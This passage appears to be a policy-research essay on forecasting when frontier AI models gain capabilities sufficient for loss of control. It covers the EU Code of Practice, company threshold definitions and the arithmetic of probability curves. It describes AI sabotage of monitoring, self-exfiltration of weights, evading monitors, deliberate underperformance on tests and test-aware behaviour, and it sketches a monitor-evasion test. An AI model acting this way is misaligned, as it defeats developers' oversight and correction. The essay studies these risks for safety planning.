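# Forecasting when frontier AI models will have capabilities sufficient for loss of control

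## What a threshold forecast is and why risk frameworks ask for one

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, publish policies for the catastrophic risks these systems may bring. Such a policy, called a frontier risk framework, states which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which new safeguards are required. For example, a company might set one at the point where a model can do the work of the company's research staff, and promise tighter security and closer monitoring from then on. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example that shows what a framework usually contains.

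Some of the risks come from what people could do with a model, such as carrying out an attack with a biological weapon, and others come from the model's own behavior. Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. A model would need considerable abilities to cause this against the wishes of the people running it. For example, it might have to work for long stretches without help or hide its actions from its overseers.

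A threshold forecast is a probability distribution over the date when a model first crosses a capability threshold. If T is the number of months until the crossing, the forecast is the function F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that the crossing has happened by month t. For example, a hypothetical developer might forecast F(6) = 0.10, F(18) = 0.50 and F(54) = 0.90 for a loss-of-control threshold. This means a 10% chance of crossing within 6 months, a 50% chance within 18 months, and a 10% chance that the threshold has still not been crossed after 54 months.

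A threshold forecast estimates only when a model will have a capability. A 50% chance of crossing the threshold within 18 months does not mean a 50% chance of losing control in that time, because a model able to evade its overseers may have no propensity (tendency) to do so, and safeguards may stop it if it tries.

### Why a company would want a date

A company could apply its framework using tests alone, testing each new model and adding safeguards when one crosses the threshold. This works if the safeguards are ready or nearly ready. Some will be, since a company that already filters its model's outputs can probably tighten the filter in days. Other safeguards need new hardware, staff or research, and their lead time (the time it takes to build a safeguard and verify that it works) is plausibly months or years.

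The lead time for a few safeguards is hard to estimate. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts to accompany the European Union's AI law, includes a sample threshold for automated cyberattacks. A model that reached it would need SL4, a demanding security standard from the research institute RAND. According to the draft, security measures that met this standard did not yet exist and were still being researched. A company that waited for a positive test before starting work on them would have to complete that research before it could meet the standard.

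Suppose that a safeguard against loss of control takes the illustrative developer a year to build. If the developer waits for the test before starting, it will have the model for a year without the safeguard. If it starts today, the safeguard will be late only if a model crosses the threshold within twelve months. By the developer's own forecast, the chance of that is between 10% (the figure for month 6) and 50% (the figure for month 18). The developer can weigh that risk against the downsides of starting now or of slowing down the next model.

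Late safeguards need not be dangerous, because the company can keep the model off the market until they are ready and accept the lost sales. Delaying release works fairly well against risks that arise when outsiders get hold of a model. It works less well against loss of control, because a model that its makers cannot reliably direct is already a hazard on their own computers during training and internal use. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final version of the EU code, count AI models among the insider threats against which a developer must secure its systems. Their examples include a model that copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage.

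A company that relies on a safety margin still needs a forecast. It can set the alarm well below the dangerous level of capability, which gives it time to build safeguards after the alarm goes off. Companies need such a margin, and under Measure 4.1 of the final Code they must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability. But the margin is measured in capability, not time, so to know whether it is wide enough for a safeguard that takes a year to build, a company has to forecast how much its models will improve in a year.

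### The forecasting duty in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and further obligations on the few whose models carry systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025 and signing it is voluntary; providers that do not sign can show compliance in other ways. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the forecasting duty. In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that this chapter may also indicate future norms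 outside Europe.

The duty is in point (2)(c) of Measure 1.1. It applies to every risk for which a signatory has defined systemic risk tiers, the Code's term for levels of risk that serve as capability thresholds. Samwald and colleagues write that, for each of these risks, the signatory's framework must contain estimates of when the signatory reasonably foresees having a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that the signatory has produced with other providers. The signatory must give justifications for its estimates, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

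A signatory cannot avoid the duty for loss of control by declining to define tiers. Under Measure 4.1, signatories may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached, so there is always a further tier whose date can be forecast.

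The signatory has to forecast when its own models will cross the threshold. Public forecasts of when AI in general will reach some level are only indirect evidence, because a company behind the frontier will cross later than the leader, and any company's date depends on training runs it may decide not to pay for. The company knows its plans better than an outside forecaster does. On the natural reading, an unreleased model counts too, because the signatory only has to "have" it. Under the Code's glossary, "model" in risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. A signatory that dated the crossing by the version it sells, with refusals and filters in place, would be using the wrong version, and its date could be off by months.

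The illustrative developer gave three percentiles, but the Code does not require any. A signatory could submit a time range such as "between one and four years" without saying how likely the date is to fall within it. The glossary also does not define "reasonably foresee". One company might give the date by which it thinks a crossing is more likely than not, another might give the earliest date it considers realistic, and both could claim to have complied.

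Other parts of the chapter cover information useful for the estimate. Under Measure 3.5, signatories use best efforts to gather relevant information from models already on the market, and the methods listed in Measure 3.1 include forecasts of general trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy. A separate report on each model must describe how the company intends to develop it further over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities. This last item is close to a short-range forecast, but it doesn't include a threshold.

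The main reader of the estimate is the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules. Signatories must give it unredacted access to their framework within five business days of approving it internally, and they must approve it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They have to publish only a summary, only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. A company can thus meet the forecasting duty without the public seeing a date. In one of the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that the AI Office will understand information about future developments as subject to change, which may encourage candour. A company whose forecast date proves too early should face few consequences, at least from the regulator.

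### How the duty changed in drafting

The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025 before the final text (Wolters Kluwer, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The second draft required signatories to forecast when their models would reach systemic risk tiers, which a company could define by the harm done. Commenters replied that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. Oliver and colleagues accepted the point, and in the third draft they narrowed the duty to forecasting the dangerous capabilities behind the tiers. This change seems right, because the date of an economic disaster depends on how people use a model and what others do to stop them, and an AI developer has no special knowledge of either.

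The July text differs from the March draft in several further respects.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What to date | Every tier that depends on specific capabilities | The next tier above the highest one reached |
| Starting point | Models already on the market | Any existing model |
| Form | In numbers where possible | Time ranges or probability distributions allowed |
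| Effort | Best efforts and state-of-the-art methods | No standard specific to the forecast |
| Stated purpose | To help prepare safeguards | None |
| Later checks | Refine and validate, for instance against historical trends | General duty to keep the framework up to date |

Most of these changes loosen the duty, and the first probably matters most. A company with several tiers now has to estimate only when it will reach the next one. If the highest tiers require the safeguards that take longest to put in place, as the SL4 example suggests they may, the company might have to start on them before it reaches the tier below, when the Code does not yet require it to estimate when they will be needed. However, forecasts for distant tiers are the least reliable, and a company is still free to make them. The new starting point is an improvement, because the March wording required a forecast even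 for a capability that already existed, if only in an unreleased model.

The March draft contained a second, shorter-term forecast. During training, signatories were to assess the model's risks at milestones fixed in advance, such as every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). If the model might reach a tier without adequate safeguards before the next milestone, they were to put the safeguards in place first. Samwald and colleagues keep a looser version of this idea in the July text. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that can reasonably foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable must take appropriate measures before it proceeds, but the signatory decides what counts as "soon".

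### What the Code means by loss of control

Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Samwald and colleagues also list possible sources of these risks, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes of goal, and power-seeking. On a plain reading, losing any one of the three abilities is enough, so a model that its makers could still switch off but could no longer retrain would qualify. The definition has no minimum size or duration, but the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks with a significant impact that can spread at scale. This excludes a case as small as a program that ignored a stop command for an hour on a single machine.

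This definition is hard to forecast against because it describes a risk without giving a level of ability that a test could detect. The list of sources also mixes what a model can do, such as self-replicate, with what it is inclined to do, such as seek power. Signatories must base their tiers on capabilities and may add propensities.

Ability and conduct are easily confused, as in the one loss-of-control tier that Oliver and colleagues sketched in the March draft, purely to illustrate the structure. A model reaches that tier when it sabotages the development and use of future models by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors into the code that runs them. This describes conduct, so to fit the July rules a company would have to restate it as an ability, perhaps the ability to carry out such sabotage without detection. A company can try to extrapolate an ability from the test scores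 of earlier models, but those scores are a poor guide to whether a future model will attempt sabotage, which depends on training that has not happened yet. The tier also belongs to a class that no model should ever reach, with monitoring and other measures to keep models below it. A forecast for it would therefore partly be a forecast of the company's own failure to prevent the event.

Each signatory therefore has to choose which abilities stand for loss of control, and two signatories may choose differently. The second draft would have put all tiers on a fixed scale, comparable across companies, but the drafters dropped this in March because it conflicted with letting companies define tiers in different ways. At the third meeting of the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, participants considered combining companies' estimates into an overall industry view, according to CADE's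 *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Unless the companies first agree on a common event to forecast, the combined figure would average dates for different events.

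## Defining the event: which capabilities count as sufficient for loss of control

The illustrative developer gives a 50% chance that one of its models will cross a loss-of-control threshold within 18 months. In month 18, someone has to decide whether this has happened. If the threshold is defined only as "capabilities sufficient for loss of control", two competent engineers could disagree about the same test results, and the developer could claim to have been right either way. The developer therefore needs to define the event more precisely for its percentages to be meaningful.

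### Four events that are easy to confuse

Suppose AI agents write much of a developer's code and a separate program, the monitor, checks the code for sabotage. The developer could forecast when a model will be able to insert a flaw that the monitor misses, which is a capability. It could forecast when a model will tend to do this without being told to, which is a propensity. It could forecast when its staff will lose control, for example because a model has used such flaws to keep running after a shutdown order. Or it could forecast when a loss of control will end in catastrophe, such as mass casualties.

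The probabilities of these events can differ greatly. Suppose the illustrative developer gives a 50% chance that a model has the capability by month 18, a 10% chance that such a model also has the propensity, and a 20% chance that a model with both gets past the remaining safeguards. The chance of losing control by this route is then roughly 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%, which is a fiftieth of the chance that a model has the capability.

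The events can occur in a different order from the one above. A weak model may lie often but do little harm, so a propensity can appear long before the capability that would make it dangerous. Humans can also lose control without any misconduct by the model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a scenario in which AI development speeds up so much that new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them, and another in which staff rely on AI for so long that they lose the skill to supervise it. This is why several developers treat the ability to do AI research as a loss-of-control capability.

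Loss of control also comes in degrees. A company that could not shut down a widely used model for three days might have lost control under the EU Code's definition, if the effects were serious enough, but not under Meta's, which covers only situations in which humans cannot feasibly regain the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down the system. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, grades these events by severity and persistence into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A forecast of an actual loss of control would have to specify the degree, because different degrees could occur many years apart.

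A threshold forecast should predict when models will have the capability, rather than when they will be inclined to use it. A company can test for the capability by instructing a model to use it. Tests of propensity are easier for a model to fool because, as xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) acknowledges, a model that recognises a test may change its behavior. The drawback of forecasting capability is that a company may spend heavily on safeguards against a model that would never have misbehaved. Meta similarly writes that a theoretical ability does not show whether a model is likely to use it in practice. Propensity should therefore inform what a company does once a model has the capability, but it is a poor trigger for starting work on safeguards that take a year to build.

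### What the published thresholds measure

Twelve AI developers had published safety policies of this kind when METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A METR template and the frameworks of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI show how widely the definitions differ.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, and METR does not present it as an ideal. The August 2025 version has two tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the AI R&D tier if it can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it speeds up the work of machine-learning researchers more than twofold. METR is concerned that AI progress could become self-reinforcing and outpace oversight.

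The "or" matters for a forecast because the two conditions could be met years apart. The eight-hour condition is close to a time horizon (the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate), and outside organisations can measure it. The twofold condition depends on what the company counts as work. If a model halves the time researchers spend writing code, but experiments still wait just as long for computing power, a company could report either that it has met the condition or that it is far from meeting it.

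METR's sabotage tier covers a model that could sabotage safety-critical processes inside an AI company. Any one of five results is enough:

- undermining security so that the model can copy its own weights out of the company;
- undermining critical safety research;
- making successor systems misaligned in a way that is irreversible or that nobody detects;
- subverting monitoring or control;
- setting up lasting rogue copies inside the company with substantial access to computing power or other resources.

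METR keeps this tier separate because the ability to sabotage may differ from the ability to do research. This seems right, since a good research engineer is not necessarily good at hiding things from colleagues. But METR gives no test for this tier, and it warns that its tier descriptions do not always include a way to measure them.

Numerical tiers also go out of date. METR revised the template in November 2025 and added a cyberattack tier at 40 expert hours, above the existing one at eight. A company whose models have passed the lower tier cannot reuse its old forecast unchanged for the higher one.

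Meta had no loss-of-control threshold until April 2026, when it published the second version of its framework. Meta focuses on two ways control could fail, rather than listing the possible harms, many of which it considers unforeseeable. People could become unable to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or to monitor its behavior in operation. Meta tests in two stages for the abilities that could cause these failures.

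The first stage is a checkpoint with fairly simple tasks, and a model that passes any one of them goes on to the second stage. For example, Meta tests whether a model can consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. It tests whether the model can alter its performance on benchmarks when prompted to. It also gives the model a main task and a side task with competing goals, to see whether it can do both without doing the main task much worse.

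The second stage is far harder. The model might have to do research typical of a senior research engineer at Meta, or identify the monitoring systems around it and bypass them undetected. If Meta judges that a model could substantially contribute to one of its scenarios, it does further analysis to decide whether the risk is "high" or "critical". So "the date when Meta reaches its loss-of-control threshold" could refer to the checkpoint, the harder tests or either rating. These dates could easily be a year or more apart, so a forecast that doesn't name the stage is not very informative.

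Google DeepMind also changed its thresholds recently. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) had two illustrative levels of "instrumental reasoning". At Level 1, a model knows enough about its situation, and is stealthy enough at getting around basic oversight, that without added safeguards the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At Level 2, the company cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

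Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April and was still the newest version on the company's list in July. It keeps Level 1 almost word for word, renames it the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, and attaches rules for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It also drops Level 2, so any forecast made in October 2025 of when a Google model would reach that level is now about an event the company no longer defines.

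The surviving wording is also hard to resolve. "Enough" awareness, "basic" oversight and "significantly" undermining control are matters of judgment, and "cannot rule out" means that crossing the threshold depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the model. If the evaluators' tests get worse, they can rule out less, and the same model crosses the threshold earlier. This may be sensible for a safety rule, because a lack of evidence should not count as reassurance, but it means that part of the uncertainty in a forecast is about the company's future testing.

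Google DeepMind has two further levels for AI research. A model reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Because the acceleration level is defined by an outcome, the company can confirm it only after the speed-up has happened, which makes it a poor guide to when to start building safeguards. However, the company also sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level.

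Meta uses nearly the same phrase about acceleration but attaches numbers to it. Meta would consider progress to have accelerated if its model saturates benchmarks (reaches the top of their useful range) within six months of their public release. This must hold across several fields, and in each field for at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period. The rule is easier to resolve than Google's, because two people could mostly agree on whether it had been met. Its weakness is that the date depends on how hard benchmark designers make their tests. If they respond to fast progress with much harder tests, saturation takes longer and the threshold is met later.

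xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a threshold in August 2025 that did not concern a capability. Under xAI's rule, it would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. This is a propensity. A company can change it by retraining the model, so the score may cross the line one month and cross back the next, and no trend in capability would predict the date.

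xAI did not follow the rule for long either. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, a week after publishing the framework. xAI justified exceeding its propensity limit partly on grounds of capability, saying that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities (abilities with both harmless and harmful uses) than Grok 4 and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant. Another complaint in the post is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That may go a little too far, since a model that deceives its overseers is central to many accounts of loss of control, but a pass mark of 50% honesty would reassure few people.

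xAI promised quantitative thresholds in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published in December. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, adopts the Code's definition of loss of control but sets no numerical threshold for it. xAI calls the exact scenarios speculative and hard to specify. It refers to risk tiers without defining one for loss of control, so outsiders have no defined event to forecast. xAI may have given the AI Office more detail than it gave the public.

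Meta also uses MASK, but more defensibly. Once a model reaches the capability checkpoint, Meta requires it to score at least 40% on MASK and stay within a limit on a test of misaligned behavior by agents. A forecaster can therefore try to date the checkpoint and leave the company to decide what to do about propensity when a model gets there.

| Threshold | What it measures | Main obstacle to resolving it |
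|---|---|---|
| METR, AI R&D tier | Capability, or a measured speed-up | Two conditions that may come true at different times |
| METR, sabotage tier | Capability | No test |
| Meta, first-stage checkpoint | Capability | "Consistently" has no number |
| Google DeepMind, stealth level | Capability, relative to basic oversight | Depends on what evaluators can rule out |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Outcome | "Substantially" has no number |
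| xAI, August 2025 | Propensity | Retraining can reverse it |

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) divides these capabilities differently, with separate thresholds for advanced autonomy and loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist. This is slightly too strong, since Meta has published some numbers, but it remains unclear whether a model that passes Meta's tests is close to the point at which Meta could lose control of it.

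### Why sufficiency depends on safeguards and access

An ability that is harmless at one company might be sufficient for loss of control at another, even if their models are identical. The first company might run its model on isolated machines without internet access and have a person review every line of code it writes. The second might let thousands of copies edit the software that trains and monitors future models, and review only a small sample of the edits.

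Let c(t) be the relevant ability of a company's best model in month t, and let d(t) be the ability a model would need to defeat the safeguards in place that month. The crossing date T is the first month in which c(t) ≥ d(t). Forecasters usually think about c, which rises as models improve, but the company controls much of d. It lowers d when it gives its agents more permissions or reviews less of their work, and raises d when it installs a better monitor. The company could therefore cross the threshold without a new model, for example if a manager approves wider access to the servers.

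A forecaster could make several different assumptions about safeguards. Assuming none gives an early date and a clear test. Assuming whatever safeguards the company will have at the time comes closest to the real danger, but requires the forecaster to predict the company's security budget as well as its models. A third option is to specify a fixed set of safeguards and permissions, such as those in use on the day of the forecast, and ask when a model could defeat them.

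The fixed set of safeguards is usually the best choice for planning, provided that it leaves out the safeguard whose timing is in question. Suppose the illustrative developer is deciding whether to start building a new monitor, which would take a year. Its median date for capabilities sufficient for loss of control is 18 months away with today's safeguards and would be 30 months away with the monitor. If the developer uses the 30-month figure as its forecast, it may conclude that the monitor can wait, even though that figure assumes the monitor is already running. The developer should forecast against today's safeguards and use the 30-month figure only to estimate how much the monitor would delay the date.

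A fixed set becomes unrealistic as the developer gives its agents more to do. The developer then has to issue a new forecast for the new arrangement rather than quietly reinterpret the old one. If it reinterpreted the old one, outsiders could not tell whether the date moved because the models improved or because the developer changed the question.

### A checklist of resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether and when the event has happened. For a loss-of-control threshold, they should settle at least these questions.

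- Whose model counts? Under the Code it is the signatory's own, whereas a forecast about "frontier AI" refers to whichever company gets there first.
- Does an internal model count? It should, as it does on the natural reading of the Code. Google DeepMind conducts its critical capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, so a model in internal use could be past a threshold for months before the formal assessment took place.
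- Which version, and with what tools? The evaluators should test the least restricted version, as under the Code, and give it the software tools that the company's own staff would.
- Which test? The forecaster should name it, and keep the tasks fixed and out of the training data. There should also be a fallback in case the tasks leak.
- How reliable must the model be? A success rate of 50% has quite different meanings for different abilities, as the calculation below shows.
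- Which date counts? Training may finish in March, the test may take place in May and the announcement may follow in August.
- What happens if the result is unclear? A model might underperform on purpose. Meta deals with this in its harder tests by treating an ability to evade detection as present if evaluators cannot rule it out with reasonable confidence.
- Who decides, and by when? At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level.
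- What happens if the company rewrites its framework? The old forecast should still resolve under the old rules.

A model with a 50% chance of carrying out one act of sabotage undetected has only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of carrying out five in a row undetected, if the acts are independent. At 90% per act, the chance is about 59%. A saboteur may not get a second attempt, whereas a research assistant that fails half the time can usually try again. This fits METR's view that strategic sabotage requires high reliability on long projects, and it suggests that developers should not reuse the 50% figure from research tasks without considering what the model would have to do.

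The hardest question is probably who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The people who know the model best work for the company that would then have to delay a product. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that framework, criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. xAI likewise bases its final decision on an overall judgment of all the evidence. Companies may have to rely on such judgment when deciding whether to release a model, because tests miss things. But for scoring a forecast, it helps to have an outsider apply a rule that leaves little room for discretion, even if the rule is cruder than the company's judgment.

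### Rewriting a vague threshold

One result in METR's sabotage tier is that a model could cause harm by "subverting monitoring or control mechanisms". This describes the danger adequately but is too vague to forecast, since almost any model could subvert some monitor some of the time. The illustrative developer might replace it with the following rule, which uses invented numbers.

The threshold is crossed when a model trained by the developer, released or not, succeeds in at least 250 of 500 attempts on a fixed test. The test has 50 tasks from the developer's own engineering work, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours, and the model attempts each task ten times. In every attempt, an outside evaluator instructs the model to complete the task and to insert a specified flaw into the monitoring software. An attempt succeeds if the model does both and the monitor raises no alarm.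 The evaluator uses the most capable version of the model, without refusal training, and gives it the permissions that the developer's coding agents had on the day of the forecast. The monitor is the version in use on that day, set to raise a false alarm on 1% of honest work. The evaluator runs the test within 30 days of the end of training and reports the result within another 30 days. If the evaluator finds signs of deliberate underperformance and cannot rule it out by the reporting deadline, the threshold counts as crossed. The crossing date is the day training ended.

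The pairing of a main task with a hidden side task comes from Meta's tests. The test measures capability because the model is told to insert the flaw, so even a model with no inclination towards sabotage can pass. Specifying a false-alarm rate prevents the developer from changing the result by adjusting the monitor. A monitor that flags everything would catch every attempt but would be useless in practice. The 50% success rate is deliberately low for sabotage, since a single hidden flaw in the monitoring software could be enough to stop it from working.

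The rule covers only one kind of sabotage, so a model that could corrupt training data but not the monitor would stay below the threshold. Fifty tasks may not represent the developer's work very well, and running 500 attempts of this length would be expensive. The number 250 is also not a natural boundary between safety and danger. A developer worried about these gaps could write similar rules for the other results in the tier and forecast the first date on which a model meets any of them. That date will be no later than the earliest of the separate dates, and may be much earlier than the date for the original rule.

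## Stating the forecast: percentiles, confidence levels and what they commit to

The illustrative developer has to state how likely one of its models is to have crossed the threshold by each date. Its forecast of 6, 18 and 54 months at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles gives three points on the cumulative distribution function F(t), the probability of a crossing by month t. F(t) can never fall as t increases, because a model that has crossed by March has also crossed by April.

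### Reading the curve in both directions

A reader can use the forecast to look up the probability for a given date or the date for a given probability. The second lookup gives a percentile. Q(p), the first month in which F(t) reaches p, is the inverse of F. "There is a 30% chance of a crossing within 12 months" means F(12) = 0.30, and "the 30th percentile is 12 months" means Q(0.30) = 12. These are the same claim if F rises smoothly.

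METR's template framework has blanks for the developer to state "a …% probability within … months" and then list its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. All four are points on the same cumulative probability curve, so they must be consistent. For example, a developer would contradict itself by writing "60% within 12 months" and then giving a 50th percentile of 18 months, because the probability of having crossed the threshold cannot be higher by month 12 than by month 18.

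Each percentile also commits the developer to a probability that no model will cross the threshold by that date. The developer in the example puts the 10th percentile at 6 months, and so claims a 90% chance of no crossing in the first six months. A crossing in month 4 would be surprising but would not prove the forecast wrong, because the developer gave crossings that early a chance of up to 10%. Only a record of many forecasts can show whether such surprises happen too often.

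### Percentiles, confidence and the probability of harm

The word "confidence" can make a forecast ambiguous. The illustrative developer could truthfully write that it is 90% confident that the threshold is at least 6 months away, or that it is 90% confident of crossing it within 54 months. If someone shortens either statement to a date followed by "(90% confidence)", readers can't tell which was meant, and the two dates are four years apart.

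The range from 6 to 54 months is an 80% probability interval for the crossing date. A confidence interval in classical statistics is different because it comes from a method that would capture the true value of a fixed quantity in the stated share of cases if analysts repeated it on many fresh samples. Suppose the developer fits a line to the test scores of its last ten models and calculates an 80% confidence interval of 14 to 23 months for the date when the line reaches the threshold. The width of this interval reflects how much the scores scatter around the line, but not the chance that progress speeds up or that the company cancels its next training run. If the developer reported 14 and 23 months as its 10th and 90th percentiles, its forecast would probably be much too narrow.

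Confidence in a test result concerns a model that already exists. A model that succeeds in 240 of the 500 sabotage attempts, ten short of the developer's threshold, has a measured success rate of 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 52% if the attempts are independent. (Ten attempts at the same task probably aren't, so the real interval is wider.) The developer can infer little from this about when a later model will pass. But doubts about today's model can affect the early part of the forecast. If the developer thinks there is a 15% chance that its best model already has the ability and the test failed to bring it out, then its 10th percentile for having the ability is today. Its 10th percentile for passing the test could still be 6 months away, so the developer should state which one it is forecasting.

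Intelligence analysts use "confidence" in another sense. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) explains that probability is the chance that a statement is true, whereas confidence is how sound a basis the analyst has for judging that chance. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. The illustrative developer might give a 50% chance of crossing within 18 months with low confidence, because it has only a few test results. A reader might take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely", a mistake that Friedman and colleagues think is common among foreign policy analysts. The developer can prevent this misreading by explaining how far it expects the median to move after testing its next model.

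None of these figures is the probability of harm. As CSET explains, the EU Code requires providers to estimate that probability separately, along with the severity of the harm. METR's template quotes an example of a limit on harm, which allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would be a mistake to compare such a limit with a developer's chance of crossing a capability threshold within a year.

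### Working through the illustrative forecast

To find the probability for months other than 6, 18 and 54, the developer has to choose a curve through its three points. A lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve, fits them well because the percentiles are evenly spaced as ratios: 18 is three times 6, and 54 is three times 18. Its median is 18 months and its spread, sigma, is ln(3)/1.2816, or about 0.857. (On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle.) The formula is

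F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln 18) / 0.857),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For 12 months this gives Φ(−0.473), or about 32%. A safeguard that takes a year to build, started today, would therefore have about a 32% chance of being late, where the three percentiles alone gave only a range of 10% to 50%.

Now suppose that 12 months pass and no model crosses. The developer can discard the part of the curve that lies in the past and rescale the rest:

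P(T ≤ t | T > 12) = (F(t) − F(12)) / (1 − F(12)).

This reaches one half when F(t) is about 0.66, which happens 25.6 months after the original forecast, so the median is now 13.6 months away. The median date has moved back by more than seven months. This shift follows from the original forecast without any change of mind by the developer, though an outsider might mistake it for a quiet revision. The chance of a crossing in the next 12 months has risen from 32% to 46%, so the later date does not mean that the danger has receded.

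The Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires signatories to assess their framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. A developer that repeated "18 months" at its first annual assessment would have moved its median 4.4 months later than its original forecast implied, and should explain why. There may be a good reason, since a year of test results usually shifts a forecast more than the absence of a crossing alone.

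The curve so far assumes that a crossing will eventually happen, but the company could go bankrupt, abandon frontier training or find that its methods stop improving. Suppose the developer gives a 20% chance that none of its models ever crosses, and keeps the lognormal curve for the other 80%. If G(t) is the old curve, the new one is F(t) = 0.8 × G(t). It reaches 50% when G(t) is 0.625, so the median moves from 18 to about 23.7 months. There is no longer a 90th percentile, because F(t) never rises above 80%, and the developer should write "none" in that blank rather than invent a large number.

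| | Original forecast | After 12 months without a crossing | Original, with a 20% chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 6 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| 50th percentile | 18 | 25.6 | 23.7 |
| 90th percentile | 54 | 64.5 | None |
| Chance in the next 12 months | 32% | 46% | 25% |

*Illustrative figures. Percentiles are in months from the date of the original forecast.*

A developer that puts its 90th percentile at 54 months has already limited the chance of never crossing to 10%, so it can't add a 20% chance without changing its percentiles. The chance of never crossing also grows as time passes without a crossing. After 12 months it rises from 20% to about 27%, and the median is then 23.3 months away, hardly closer than it was a year earlier. Because "never" can't be confirmed, the developer might replace it with "not within ten years".

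### Why an average date misleads

The mean of the original lognormal curve is 26 months, eight months later than the median, because a small chance of very long waits pulls the average up. There is about a 67% chance that a model crosses before the mean date, so a company that planned to have its safeguards ready by then would probably be late. If the developer allows for any chance that no model ever crosses, the mean is no longer finite.

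Giving the "most likely date" is no better. The lognormal curve is steepest at about 8.6 months, so the most likely single month for a crossing is the ninth. The developer could describe the same forecast as "about 9 months" (the most likely month), "about 18 months" (the median) or "about 26 months" (the mean), and using percentiles avoids this confusion.

### What three percentiles leave open

The developer's three percentiles also fit other curves, such as F(t) = t² / (t² + 324), which equals exactly 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 at 6, 18 and 54 months. At 12 months this curve gives 31%, almost the same as the lognormal. But the two curves differ in the tails. The chance of a crossing within two months is 1.2% on this curve and 0.5% on the lognormal, and the 99th percentile is 179 months rather than 132.

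The early tail probably matters most, since an early crossing would leave the least time to prepare, and both curves could be badly wrong there. Models are finished one at a time, so the true curve should jump when a training run ends. Suppose the developer will finish training a model in month 2 and thinks it has an 8% chance of crossing. F(2) is then at least 8%, which is compatible with a 10th percentile of 6 months but many times higher than the value on either smooth curve. The developer could fix this by adding a 1st or 5th percentile or, better, by giving a separate probability for each scheduled training run. It could fix the late tail by stating the chance that no model crosses within ten years.

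### Forecasts that assume uninterrupted development

Suppose the developer's 50% chance of crossing within 18 months assumes that development continues without interruption. If it gives a 70% chance that this will be so, and a 20% chance of crossing within 18 months if there is an interruption, the overall chance is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41.

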